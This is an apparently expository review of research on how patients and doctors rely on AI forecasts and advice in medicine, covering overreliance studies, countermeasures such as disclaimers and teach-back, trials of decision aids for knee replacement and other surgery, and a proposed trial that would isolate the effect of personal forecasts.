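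| | Classified as highly sensitive | Classified as low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| **Effective drug** (70% recover with it, 20% without) | | |
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% |
| Rated effectiveness (correct answer 50) | 70 | 51 |
| **Useless drug** (70% recover either way) | | |
| Patients given the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness (correct answer 0) | 68 | 47 |

The doctors' decisions made the error harder to see. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left only 3 untreated patients for comparison. About 65% of this group recovered, compared with 48% of the other group, because the doctors treated it more often. The classification therefore seemed to come true, like the self-fulfilling forecasts described earlier. In the second experiment, recovery was equally common in both groups, but the doctors still saw many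 patients take the drug and get better.

These doctors knew nothing about the disease or whether anyone had tested the AI, so it was reasonable to follow it at first. Their final ratings are harder to defend, because they gave them after seeing 60 outcomes. No group saw the patients without a classification, so some doctors might have believed the useless drug worked even without one. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, using a classification they did not attribute to AI. People may trust official-looking categories whatever their source. In the first experiment, doctors' attitudes to AI did not predict which patients they treated.

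The dermatologists, who mostly ignored correct advice, were in a very different position because they could examine each lesion themselves and had an average of 15 years' experience. The more experienced ones relied on the AI less. A surgeon forecasting pain a year after a knee replacement probably falls between the two groups, knowing the operation well but perhaps never hearing how a particular patient is doing a year later.

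Showing sources with an AI's answer may also affect how much doctors rely on it. The dermatologists saw only a mark on a scale, whereas CORA's users saw sources and judged whether each one supported its answer. When only CORA was right, doctors switched to its answer in 77% of cases if they thought at least one source supported it, and in 34% if they thought none did. When only the doctor was right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

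Those last numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random, so harder questions could explain part of the gap. Still, a forecast that cites a study of 10,000 patients could mislead a surgeon in the same way if those patients were quite unlike the surgeon's own. The tool should describe the study's patients next to the reference.

### Whether patients recognise bad advice

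Patients can sometimes tell that a chatbot is wrong. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 adults, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 chatbot replies about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a feverish child. Depending on the reply, 62% to 87% of participants rated the accurate replies as accurate, and 11% to 36% rated the five inaccurate ones as accurate. Few believed that heartburn is never dangerous, but more than a third accepted eye strain or dehydration as the likely cause of a headache with disturbed vision.

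Tone made little difference. Among the accurate replies, those written in a confident tone scored 5.4 out of 7 for sounding confident, and those written tentatively scored 5.3. The inaccurate replies averaged only 4.0, so people may have heard confidence in whatever they already found believable. (In an experiment described earlier, an explicit "I'm not sure" did make people agree with an AI less often.)

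The study is exploratory, and its results concern what people said they would do about common symptoms. An AI generated the replies, and Denecke and Gabarron judged their accuracy without asking a clinician. All participants saw the replies in the same order, and accuracy, tone and disclaimers did not vary independently.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four doctors rated a language model's answers to 150 real patient questions and put 44% of them in a low-accuracy group, though many of these were doubtful rather than plainly wrong. Across three experiments with 300 people, participants said they were likely to follow the low-accuracy answers and rated them about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. They did no better than chance at telling which answers came from a doctor, and were about as confident when they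 were wrong as when they were right. They found the AI's answers, including the inaccurate ones, slightly easier to understand than the doctors'.

A wrong forecast is more like these doubtful answers than the claim about heartburn. Most people know something about heartburn, but nobody can tell from general knowledge whether the chance of a good knee outcome is 80% or 65%.

Habitual dependence on AI may make overreliance worse. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* (2026), Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues showed people a hospital's discharge instructions beside an AI's version, which was randomly either correct or deliberately wrong about important medical details. The first experiment had 338 students and three errors per incorrect text, and the second had 563 online workers and six errors. They also asked participants how much they habitually depended on AI, which the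 researchers call learned dependency.

In both experiments, people trusted the correct version more, but this difference shrank as dependency increased. In the second, people of average dependency trusted it only 0.2 points more on a five-point scale, even with the original text alongside. Each extra point of dependency reduced the difference by 0.46, so on the fitted line the difference disappears less than half a point above average dependency. Bolding the key passages, including the errors, had no effect.

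The researchers randomised the errors but could not randomise dependency on AI, which participants reported themselves. Heavy users may differ from others in many ways, and one of the questions about trust was whether people trust AI tools, so the experiments don't show that using AI makes people less critical. However, they found that giving people an easy way to check is not enough, and a patient with a forecast usually has no original to check it against.

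### Right answers that patients do not use

The largest of these studies, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, shows that overreliance is not the only danger. In the study, 1,298 British adults read medical scenarios and said what might be wrong and what they should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants used either one of three language models from 2024 or their usual source, such as a search engine.

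When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition 95% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, which was worse than the group without them, and they were no better than that group at choosing what to do. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. Of the conditions users listed, 39% were correct, only slightly higher than the 34% for all the conditions the models had suggested.

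Newer models may ask better questions, but they still depend on what the patient tells them. If the woman with the bad knee forgets to mention her diabetes, she gets a forecast for someone without it. She may then follow that forecast faithfully, or remember only the part that suits her. Testing the model alone would not show what patients leave out or how they use the forecast.

### What systems in clinical use add

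Endoscopy, in which doctors examine the gut with a camera, provides the best evidence from routine care. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, review trials of software that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy. Across 28 randomised trials with 23,861 participants, the software raised the detection rate of adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer, by about 20%. Doctors also removed more harmless tissue, which is consistent with sometimes acting on false alarms. In a Spanish screening programme, doctors found advanced growths in about 35% of examinations, with or without the software.

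Good results in one hospital may not hold elsewhere. In a single-centre trial, AI cut the share of stomach tumours that doctors missed from 27.3% to 6.1%. But in a trial of 29,514 people at 24 hospitals, doctors found tumours in 1.42% of patients when they used AI and 1.25% when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

Doctors don't always defer to such systems, and sometimes they shouldn't. Experienced endoscopists were more accurate than software that both found and classified polyps when the task was classification (75.2% against 71.6%). When the two agreed, accuracy was 78.1%. *Reliability of LLMs* cites a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone, which suggests they relied on it too little.

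These findings carry over to forecasts only in part. An endoscopist can look at the spot the software has marked, and a laboratory can examine the tissue within days, but a surgeon can't check a prediction about next year's pain in either way. Agreement between surgeon and model may also be less reassuring for a forecast. If the surgeon's experience and the model's training data both come from patients whom surgeons selected for their fitness, both can be too optimistic. The trials support the view that an AI system's effect depends on who uses it and where, but a higher detection rate doesn't show how often doctors followed wrong advice.

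### When the doctor and the AI disagree

If the patient can see both the AI's opinion and the clinician's, she may have to choose between them. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, 2025) tested this with 1,606 American adults, who imagined that a scan had found a small nodule in their lung. They could have another scan in six months or a more detailed one immediately.

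| What participants read | Followed the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone: wait six months | 63% |
| Radiologist and AI: wait six months | 63% |
| Radiologist: wait; AI: scan now | 48% |
| Radiologist: scan now; AI: wait | 64% |

When the AI and the radiologist disagreed, people's reactions depended on whose assessment was more worrying. If it was the AI's, fewer people waited, and they rated the radiologist lower. Radiologists whose assessment was more worrying than the AI's were not rated lower. People who generally want everything possible done agreed especially strongly with a radiologist who recommended more than the AI did. Those who prefer to do only what is necessary were less happy with that radiologist, but they did not agree significantly more than others with one who recommended less.

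The experiment had no group that saw a radiologist recommend an immediate scan without AI, so it can't show whether the AI's reassurance had any effect. It was also about a possible cancer, where an extra scan feels like the safe choice. But surgery for a painful knee carries its own risks, and patients may see waiting as the cautious option.

If the same pattern holds for optional surgery, it would push patients towards treatment, because an AI that favoured surgery would undermine a surgeon who advised waiting, but one that favoured waiting would do little to restrain a surgeon keen to operate. The surgeon should therefore explain what each forecast takes into account. The model's data may not show that the patient can hardly climb stairs, or the surgeon may have overlooked a risk that the model included.

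### Which countermeasures have evidence behind them

Five measures are the main candidates for reducing overreliance. The evidence for them does not show that people deciding about optional treatment follow fewer wrong forecasts while still following the right ones.

| Measure | What researchers measured | Link to optional treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician estimates first | Patients' trust | Borrowed from eye consultations |
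| Stating the forecast's limits | Trust and, in one experiment, choice of treatment | Partly tested, on an imagined kidney operation |
| Asking the patient to restate the forecast | Understanding of other health information | Borrowed from patient education |
| Preparation before the consultation | Anxiety and sense of control | Tested on surgical patients, but without a forecast |
| General disclaimer | Intention to get a second opinion | Borrowed from advice about symptoms |

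**The clinician's own estimate.** A surgeon who writes down a forecast before opening the tool can compare the two. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) suggests that patients may also prefer this order. In its two experiments, 489 and 570 people in Germany imagined visits to an eye doctor. They trusted decisions less when an AI suggested a diagnosis than when it only highlighted features of the images (5.0 against 5.4 out of 7 in the first experiment). In the second experiment, trust did not drop when the doctor assessed the images before looking at the AI's suggestion.

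Patients' opinions of the procedure don't show whether doctors make fewer mistakes. The dermatologists and CORA's users all answered before seeing the AI's advice, but some still ignored good advice and others accepted bad advice. Making an independent estimate first therefore doesn't guarantee good decisions. Neither study had a group that saw the advice first, so neither can show how much answering first helps.

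A general disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" is the easiest safeguard to add and probably the weakest. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, the share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for replies with a disclaimer and from 41% to almost 90% for replies without one. The advice itself seems to have mattered more than whether it came with a disclaimer, although the wording of the disclaimers also varied.

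Specific warnings reduce trust more than a general disclaimer does. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* compared the one-line disclaimer in its title with a series of cards about the risks of chatbots, each with an example of a bad answer. Among 500 American adults, average trust was 3.1 out of 5 with the disclaimer and 2.7 with the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks, but explaining how language models work had no clear additional effect. The cards made people who knew more about AI more confident about when to rely on it, but made people who dislike analytical thinking less confident.

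The experiment did not test whether participants followed right or wrong advice, so the cards may have moved people from overreliance towards underreliance. The kidney cancer experiment described earlier came closer to a real choice between treatments, but its warning about poor testing had no detectable effect on what people chose. A warning about a forecast's limits probably has to be specific enough for the patient to act on, such as "This forecast does not take your diabetes into account, so ask your surgeon how much that changes it."

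Nurses and doctors often use teach-back, in which patients explain in their own words what they were told. An AI program could do the same. After telling a patient that 80 in 100 people improve after surgery, it could ask her what happens to the other 20 and how many of the 100 would improve without surgery. Her answers would show whether she mistook the 80% for a promise or assumed that surgery caused all 80 improvements. Teach-back can't show whether the forecast itself is right, because a patient can accurately restate a wrong one.

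An AI system could go further by asking questions that make people think before they accept its answer. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions, and *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* cites evidence that they can reduce overreliance, though the effect varies with the task and the user. When treatment is optional, a useful question is what would make the patient choose differently. If she can't think of anything except a different number from the AI, she may be basing her decision on the forecast alone.

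**Preparation before the consultation** is the only one of the five with a trial in real patients awaiting planned surgery. In *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, Gökmen and Demir Gökmen (2026) randomly assigned 120 patients at a Turkish hospital to one of two short conversations with a nurse. In one, the nurse explained that AI supports staff without replacing them, that its information may be general or uncertain, and that the care team remains responsible. The other covered ordinary preparation for surgery.

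Patients who heard about AI were less anxious afterwards, by about 2.6 points on a standard scale, and felt more in control. Anxiety fell by at least 2 points in 48 of 60 patients in that group and in 1 of 60 in the other. Such a large difference is surprising, especially because AI played no part in these patients' care. The patients and nurses knew which conversation they were having, and the patients rated themselves straight afterwards, so some may have given the answers they thought the nurse wanted. The patients had also agreed to surgery beforehand. The trial shows that a nurse can fit such a conversation into five to seven minutes, but it doesn't show that the conversation helps anyone question a forecast.

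Of the five measures, the clinician's own estimate is useful even if it doesn't change anyone's mind on the day. If a hospital records the surgeon's estimate, the model's forecast and the eventual outcome, it can find errors that wouldn't be visible in a single case. Suppose surgeons put the chance of improvement at 60% for 100 patients to whom the model gave 80%, and 65 of them improve after surgery. The surgeons were closer, and the hospital should correct the model before using it on similar patients. To check the model's forecasts for waiting, the hospital would need a separate record of people who waited.

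## Testing whether patients decide better

Correcting the model in this way improves a hospital's forecasts, but not necessarily its patients' decisions. Only a trial can show whether patients decide better, and researchers first have to define a good decision. The result of the operation is a poor measure, because if 80 in 100 people improve after surgery, 20 in 100 who chose it for good reasons will still not improve.

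### How researchers measure a good decision

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A short quiz on the options and their outcomes | A patient can pass the quiz and still choose against her own wishes |
| Match between values and choice (concordance) | Comparing what the patient wants with the treatment she gets | Her stated preference may only echo the surgeon's advice |
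| Decisional conflict | Questions about feeling uninformed, unclear or unsure | A confident forecast can lower it even if the forecast is wrong |
| Regret | A questionnaire some months later, usually scored from 0 to 100 | People with a good result regret less, however they decided |
| Health outcome | A score for pain and function | It depends on the treatment and on luck as well as on the decision |

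Many trials judge decisions by combining knowledge and concordance. They typically count a decision as good if the patient answers at least three of five questions correctly and gets the treatment she said she preferred.

Hospitals also count operations, but a change in that number doesn't show whether a decision aid helped patients choose better. Suppose that 60 of 100 knee patients would have surgery without an aid. If a good aid leads 15 of them to decide against surgery and 15 of the other 40 to decide for it, 30 people have made a better choice and the surgery rate is still 60%. A rise can also be an improvement. In a 2017 trial by Said Ibrahim and colleagues, a decision aid raised the share of Black American patients who had a knee replacement within a year from about 8% to 15%. Black Americans have long had fewer of these operations than white Americans, so some of the extra operations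 may have corrected a shortage.

A Danish trial shows that surgery rates can differ widely while decision quality stays about the same. Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues (*Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*) randomly assigned 20 surgeons either to work through a booklet with each patient or to consult as usual. The 581 patients had severe arthritis of the hip or knee. Surgeons with the booklet scheduled 65% of their patients for surgery, compared with 87% for the other surgeons. But 43% of patients with the booklet and 44% without it made a good decision, and 58% of each group were well informed.

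A hospital that wanted fewer operations could have counted this result as a success. By six months, the gap in surgery rates had narrowed to 79% in the booklet group against 88% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The groups may also have differed from the start, because the surgeons knew which group patients were in when they recruited them. Knee patients in the booklet group rated their general health at a median of 65 out of 100, compared with 50 in the other group, so some of them may have needed surgery less.

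### The Cochrane review

Most of the evidence on decision aids comes from studies without AI. The main summary is *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. It covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants, including nine trials on joint replacement.

| Outcome | With a decision aid, compared with usual care | Certainty |
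|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (0–100) | 11.9 points higher | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as many people | High |
| Conflict from feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower | High |
| Conflict from unclear values | 7.9 points lower | High |
| Choice that matches informed values | 1.75 times as many people | Moderate |
| Regret | No difference | High |

Decision aids clearly teach people something, but there is less evidence on whether people then choose what suits them. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* rates that result as less certain because only 21 of the 209 trials contributed to it. According to Jordan (2024), in *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare*, none of the trials measured health outcomes linked to patients' preferences. For someone who wants a new knee to climb stairs, measuring such an outcome would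 mean checking whether she can climb them afterwards.

The measured effect of decision aids on whether patients choose elective surgery has shrunk over time. In the 2014 version of the review, Stacey, Légaré and colleagues found that people with a decision aid were 21% less likely to choose major elective surgery. Their 2017 version found a smaller reduction. *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries* (Cheng, Bansback and colleagues, 2023) found practically no overall effect on choosing the invasive treatment (risk ratio 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.04), though the effect varied with the type of operation. The aids still raised patients' knowledge and reduced their decisional conflict.

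The Cochrane review can't show what a personal forecast adds, because it compares decision aids with usual care, which in some trials meant general information and in others nothing. To isolate the forecast's effect, researchers would have to compare an aid that includes the forecast with the same aid without it.

### An AI decision aid in Texas

The best-known trials of an AI decision aid for optional surgery took place at one university clinic in Austin, Texas. Both tested Joint Insights, a program from the company OM1 for people considering a knee replacement. It has three parts:

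- An education module explains arthritis and compares surgical and non-surgical treatments in simple language, followed by four test questions.
- In the preference module, patients rate how much lasting pain relief they want, how ready they are to take time off for recovery, and how much surgical risk they accept. Each scale runs from "non-surgical management" to "surgical management".
- The forecast module estimates the chance of a worthwhile improvement after surgery and the chance of a serious complication.

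The model behind the forecasts was trained on data from more than 700,000 people, all of whom had had a knee replacement. Its inputs include age, weight, other illnesses, X-ray findings, mental health and current knee function. *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.77 for benefit and 0.72 for complications on independent data. The "digital twin" is the patient's data run through the model. Neither AUROC measures calibration. No peer-reviewed publication describes how the company developed and tested the model.

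The model can't forecast how a patient would do without surgery. Its single complication rate covers events as different as a joint infection and death.

In both trials, one group received the whole program and the other received only the education module. The analyses included 129 patients in the 2021 trial (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues' *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*) and 201 in the 2025 trial.

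| | 2021: whole program | 2021: education | 2025: whole program | 2025: education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision process score (0–100) | 68.9 | 48.8 | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Got the preferred treatment | 84% | 73% | 91% | 76% |
| Regret at 6–9 months (0–100) | – | – | 18.2 | 27.2 |
| Had a knee replacement | 23% | 12% | 25% | 15% |
| Knee score before (0–100, higher is better) | 38.8 | 35.7 | 37.9 | 36.5 |
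| Knee score at last follow-up | 50.7 | 42.8 | 69.5 | 47.0 |

The differences in process score and knee score were statistically significant in both trials. The differences in regret and concordance were also significant in the 2025 trial, but the difference in concordance was not significant in the 2021 trial.

The first measure, which Jayakumar and colleagues call "decision quality", sums five questions about the consultation, such as whether the surgeon offered a choice and asked what the patient preferred. The researchers left out the instrument's knowledge questions because those questions dealt mainly with surgery and would have taken patients longer. The 13-point gain in 2025 equals about two-thirds of one question, and it shows that patients remembered a fuller conversation, not that they understood their options better.

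CollaboRATE, another questionnaire about the conversation, gave mixed results. In 2021, 12% of people who had the whole program scored below the maximum, compared with 47% of the others. In 2025, the averages were 25.6 and 25.0 out of 27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most people scored at or near the top of the scale, which left little room for improvement.

Neither trial found a significant difference in surgery rates, but the program may still have affected them. In both, about 10 in 100 more people had surgery with the program, and the trials share a clinic, a tool and a type of patient. Together, they had 41 operations among 170 people with the program and 22 among 160 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2 times in 100. This is a rough calculation made after the results were known, so it is only a reason to suspect that the program led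 to more surgery. A program that forecasts only the results of surgery could well make surgery look better than it is. But the extra operations might equally have gone to people who wanted them, and surgery rates alone can't show which explanation is right.

### Too large a difference in knee scores

The most striking result in 2025 was that people who had used the whole program had better knees 6 to 9 months later. The gap was 22.5 points, larger than the 20-point improvement the researchers count as a substantial benefit for one patient.

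Extra operations can't explain it. Their contribution to the gap is

$$\text{extra share operated on}\times\text{extra points gained from surgery}.$$

The extra operations, about 10 per 100 people, cannot explain the whole gap of 22.5 points. Surgery would have to add more than 200 points to the score of each person who had one of them, on a scale that ends at 100. If surgery adds 35 points more than other treatment, the extra operations account for 3 or 4 points of the gap. In the 2021 trial, the gap was smaller, and it grew from 4.9 to 6.4 points when the researchers adjusted for surgery.

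Choosing the right people for surgery isn't a sufficient explanation either. In the 2025 program group, patients had very similar outcomes whether or not they had surgery, so the three-quarters who had no operation must have improved by roughly 30 points. People in the education group could use the same clinic's exercise, diet and counselling services, and most of them had no operation either, but they improved by about 10 points.

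Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that the program made patients more engaged, gave them more realistic expectations and helped them stick to their treatment plans. That is possible, since exercise and weight loss work only if people keep them up, but the trial did not measure whether patients exercised more or followed their plans more closely. The two groups were also about equally satisfied with the consultation.

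The timing is also hard to explain. After three months, the knee scores were 51.4 and 48.3, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers point out that recovery from a knee replacement takes at least three to six months, but only a quarter of the patients had one. If the others did better because they exercised more, some of the benefit should have appeared earlier.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers ran the trial. Patients rated their own knees, in person or by telephone, and the patients, researchers and surgeons all knew who had used the whole program. The surgeons may have given those patients more attention. Two of the researchers had helped develop the program, and their university has a royalty agreement with OM1, though they report no personal financial interest. The researchers excluded 21 people after randomisation, with similar numbers from each group.

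The groups also differed in education. In the program group, 15 people had a college education and 28 had an advanced degree, compared with 39 and 14 in the other group. Random assignment would produce a difference this large less than once in 1,000 trials. It is hard to see how the difference in education could create a 22-point gap in knee scores, but it is a reason for other researchers to repeat the trial elsewhere.

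Regret may have been lower partly because patients' knees were better. Someone who can walk comfortably is less likely to regret her decision, even if she made it carelessly. The rise in concordance is harder to explain away, but it may have occurred partly because fewer people who used the program were still unsure what they wanted.

Even if every difference is real, the forecast may not have caused any of them. The program group got a preference exercise and a personal report that patient and surgeon both reviewed, and the education group got neither. Thinking about recovery time before seeing a surgeon could by itself improve the conversation. The trials tested the whole package, so their results can't be attributed to any one part.

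### Knee trials with simpler tools

Other knee trials suggest that a forecast may not be necessary. In a 2025 Australian trial, 216 patients received standard care with or without a printed decision aid before they saw a surgeon. Two weeks after the consultation, the odds of a good decision were 3.7 times as high with the aid (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 7.8). If half of the patients without the aid had decided well, about 79% of those with it would have. Patients who had the aid also reported less decisional conflict, and the share choosing surgery did not differ between the groups.

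In this trial, a good decision meant that the patient knew the likely outcomes and chose a treatment that fitted their goals. That is a more demanding test than the Texas process score, and the two measures are too different to show which aid worked better. About a fifth of the Australian patients also did not provide data on the main outcome. Still, a printed aid needs no model and no data about the patient, so an AI aid has to improve on it to be worth the trouble.

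Nick Bansback and colleagues came closer to testing forecasts. They combined an online decision aid with a report for the surgeon on the patient's likely outcomes after knee replacement. Jayakumar and colleagues report that these patients made better decisions than those who had usual care, mostly because they knew more. Later work by the same team found no clear benefit for regret, satisfaction, quality of life or whether surgery met patients' expectations. The team suggested that patients and doctors in a busy surgical clinic had too little time to use the tools. Because the comparison was again with usual care, the effect of the individual forecasts can't be separated from that of the rest of the aid.

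The largest of these knee trials, now finished, took place in Germany. Lützner, Sedlmayr and colleagues (2026), in *Value-based Total-Knee-Replacement*, tested EKIT, a digital aid that displays a patient's symptoms and goals, checks them against the national criteria for surgery, and explains the operation. Surgeons estimate how likely the patient is to reach each goal, and EKIT does not use an AI forecast.

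Ten hospitals began with ordinary consultations and switched to EKIT at different times, in random order. Of the 1,055 patients in the analysis, 86.0% made a good decision with EKIT and 67.4% without it. A year later, regret averaged about 11 out of 100 in both groups. Surgery had met or exceeded the expectations of 83% of patients with EKIT and 82% without it. At least half of all patients who answered reported no regret, so no aid could have lowered their regret further.

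The German figures are far higher than the 43% and 44% in the Danish trial, partly because the researchers defined a good decision differently. The Danish team compared the patient's preference with the treatment she had received by six months, and counted people who were unsure as mismatched. Lange, Deckert and colleagues (2021), in *An individualized decision aid for physicians and patients for total knee replacement*, planned a similar measure for the German trial. But the final report compares the patient's preference, given straight after the consultation, with the surgeon's recommendation, so a patient who simply adopts the surgeon's view counts as a match. Most of EKIT's advantage came from knowledge, as 90% of patients passed the quiz with it and 75% without. The difference in matches was smaller, at 95% with it and 88% without.

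The German researchers also compared the surgeons' estimates with what happened. The surgeons were too optimistic about climbing stairs and walking distance, and too pessimistic about the knee's stability and range of movement, so a person's forecast needs checking as much as a model's.

In May 2026 the trial's public funder, the Innovationsausschuss beim Gemeinsamen Bundesausschuss, accepted that EKIT improves decision quality and passed the results to medical societies and other bodies for information (*Beschluss des Innovationsausschusses beim Gemeinsamen Bundesausschuss*, 2026). But it noted that the tool still needs changes and that nobody has a concrete plan for introducing it. It also doubted whether the results apply everywhere, because the hospitals did many knee replacements and nearly all their patients already wanted one. Among patients in the EKIT group who met the minimum requirements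 for surgery, only 25 of 561 decided against surgery.

### Mortality forecasts and cancer treatment

One large trial tested forecasts from a machine-learning model in a setting where patients may decide to forgo treatment. Christopher Manz and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania used a model that estimates a cancer patient's risk of dying within six months. Each week, oncologists received an email that compared how often they and their colleagues had talked with patients about prognosis and goals, and listed high-risk patients they were about to see. They also got a text message reminder on the day of the appointment.

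In the first report, from 2020, the share of high-risk patients' visits with such a conversation rose from about 4% to 15%. A 2023 follow-up found that, among patients who had died, the share who received chemotherapy or similar drugs in their last two weeks fell from 10.4% to 7.5%, but the prompts had no clear effect on hospice care or intensive care.

Drugs given so close to death rarely help, so the fall is probably good news. But like a fall in surgery, it does not show that patients decided better, because some people want treatment for as long as possible and the trial did not ask patients whether their care matched their wishes. The trial also did not separate the effect of the forecast from that of the reminders and the comparison with colleagues, which could have prompted more conversations even if the list had come from a simple rule, such as including everyone whose cancer had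 spread. The patients did not see the forecasts, so the trial shows that a forecast can help start a conversation, but not how seeing one affects a patient's choice.

### Trials under way

OSIRIS is a British trial of people aged 60 or over who have other illnesses and are considering a hip replacement, bowel cancer surgery or repair of the aorta, the body's main artery. Its ISRCTN registry entry, *A research project aimed to understand and improve the shared decision-making process* (2024), describes a plan to randomise about 40 hospitals and recruit 600 patients. Half of the hospitals get software that forecasts long-term outcomes and training for their doctors. Enrolment was due to end on 1 November 2026 and the trial in April 2027.

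The main outcomes in OSIRIS are regret and mental quality of life after six months. The Cochrane review found no effect on regret across 22 trials, so it is a hard outcome to improve. OSIRIS might still find an effect, since its patients face more serious long-term harm. One in three high-risk patients who have major surgery gets complications that lead to a lasting decline in health. The trial can't isolate the effect of the forecasts, because the other hospitals get neither the software nor the training. It is also unclear how personal the forecasts are, because the registry entry describes them both as population averages and as a forecast for the patient.

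IMAGINATIVE, a trial at Singapore General Hospital with a simpler comparison, plans to randomise 9,200 people going for elective surgery. In one group, staff see the output of CARES, a model that forecasts death and intensive-care stays, and advice linked to its score. In the other, they do the usual assessment without it. This comes close to isolating the effect of a forecast. But most of these patients have already chosen surgery, so the trial is better suited to testing whether forecasts make operations safer than whether they help people decide about having one.

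The IMAGINATIVE trial's progress is hard to establish. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Impact of Machine Learning-based Clinician Decision Support Algorithms in Perioperative Care (IMAGINATIVE)* lists it as not yet enrolling, but that may be out of date. Tundra Space's *Impact of Machine Learning-based Clinician Decision Support Algorithms in Perioperative Care* dates the entry's last update to April 2023 and gives December 2027 as the planned completion date. The team published its protocol in December 2024 (Ong, Abdullah and colleagues, *Protocol for the impact of machine learning-based clinician decision support algorithims*).

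### A trial that would isolate the forecast

To find out what a personal forecast adds, researchers could give everyone the same decision aid and vary only the numbers. Each patient would learn about the options, including a planned period of waiting, and complete the same preference exercise. Half would see a table of average results, with and without surgery, for people considering a knee replacement. The other half would see the same table with their own forecasts. Adding a third group that sees no numbers would show whether numbers help at all. Everyone would get true information and spend about the same time on it.

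Patients should record what they care about before they see the table, because a forecast can change what people say they want. They should state which treatment they are leaning towards both before and after seeing the table. In the British hip-replacement experiment, few people changed their choice after seeing the true probabilities, and a trial should test whether real patients are equally unlikely to change theirs.

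The main outcome could be the share of patients who understand the likely results of each option and get a treatment that fits the values they recorded. The researchers would have to decide in advance how to count patients who are unsure. They would report surgery rates but not count them as success or failure. Staff who don't know which group a patient is in should collect the knee scores.

Such a trial would need more patients than the ones in Texas. Suppose 60% of people decide well with average numbers and 70% with personal ones. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each group needs about

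$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6\times0.4+0.7\times0.3)}{(0.7-0.6)^2}\approx 353$$

people. With 100 in each group, only a difference of about 19 points would be as easy to detect.

Those figures assume that the researchers randomise patients. A surgeon who sees both kinds of table might start giving everyone the fuller explanation, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Randomising surgeons avoids this, but patients of the same surgeon tend to resemble each other, so each one adds less information. With 29 patients per surgeon, the median in Denmark, and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, each group needs 1 + 28 × 0.05 = 2.4 times as many patients, or about 850. Someone who doesn't know the surgeon's group should then recruit the patients, to avoid the doubt about the Danish result.

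The trial also has to check calibration, because a wrong forecast could improve several of the measures. A patient who reads that she has a 95% chance of a good knee will probably feel less conflict than one who reads 65%, whichever figure is right. The software should therefore calculate a forecast for everyone and keep it hidden from the group that sees the averages. In that group, the forecast can't affect who has surgery or what patients expect, so comparing it with their results a year later is a fair test. *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction* describes a trial with a similar comparison, in which 89 clinicians estimated the risks of 5,071 surgical patients, with a model's predictions in one group and without them in the other.

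Checking calibration takes many patients too. If only a quarter of patients have surgery, as in Texas, a trial of 700 would include about 175 operations, spread across the whole range of forecasts. The researchers would probably have to add patients from outside the trial.

If the forecasts are well calibrated but patients shown personal numbers decide no better than patients shown averages, a hospital could print a table of averages and do without the model.
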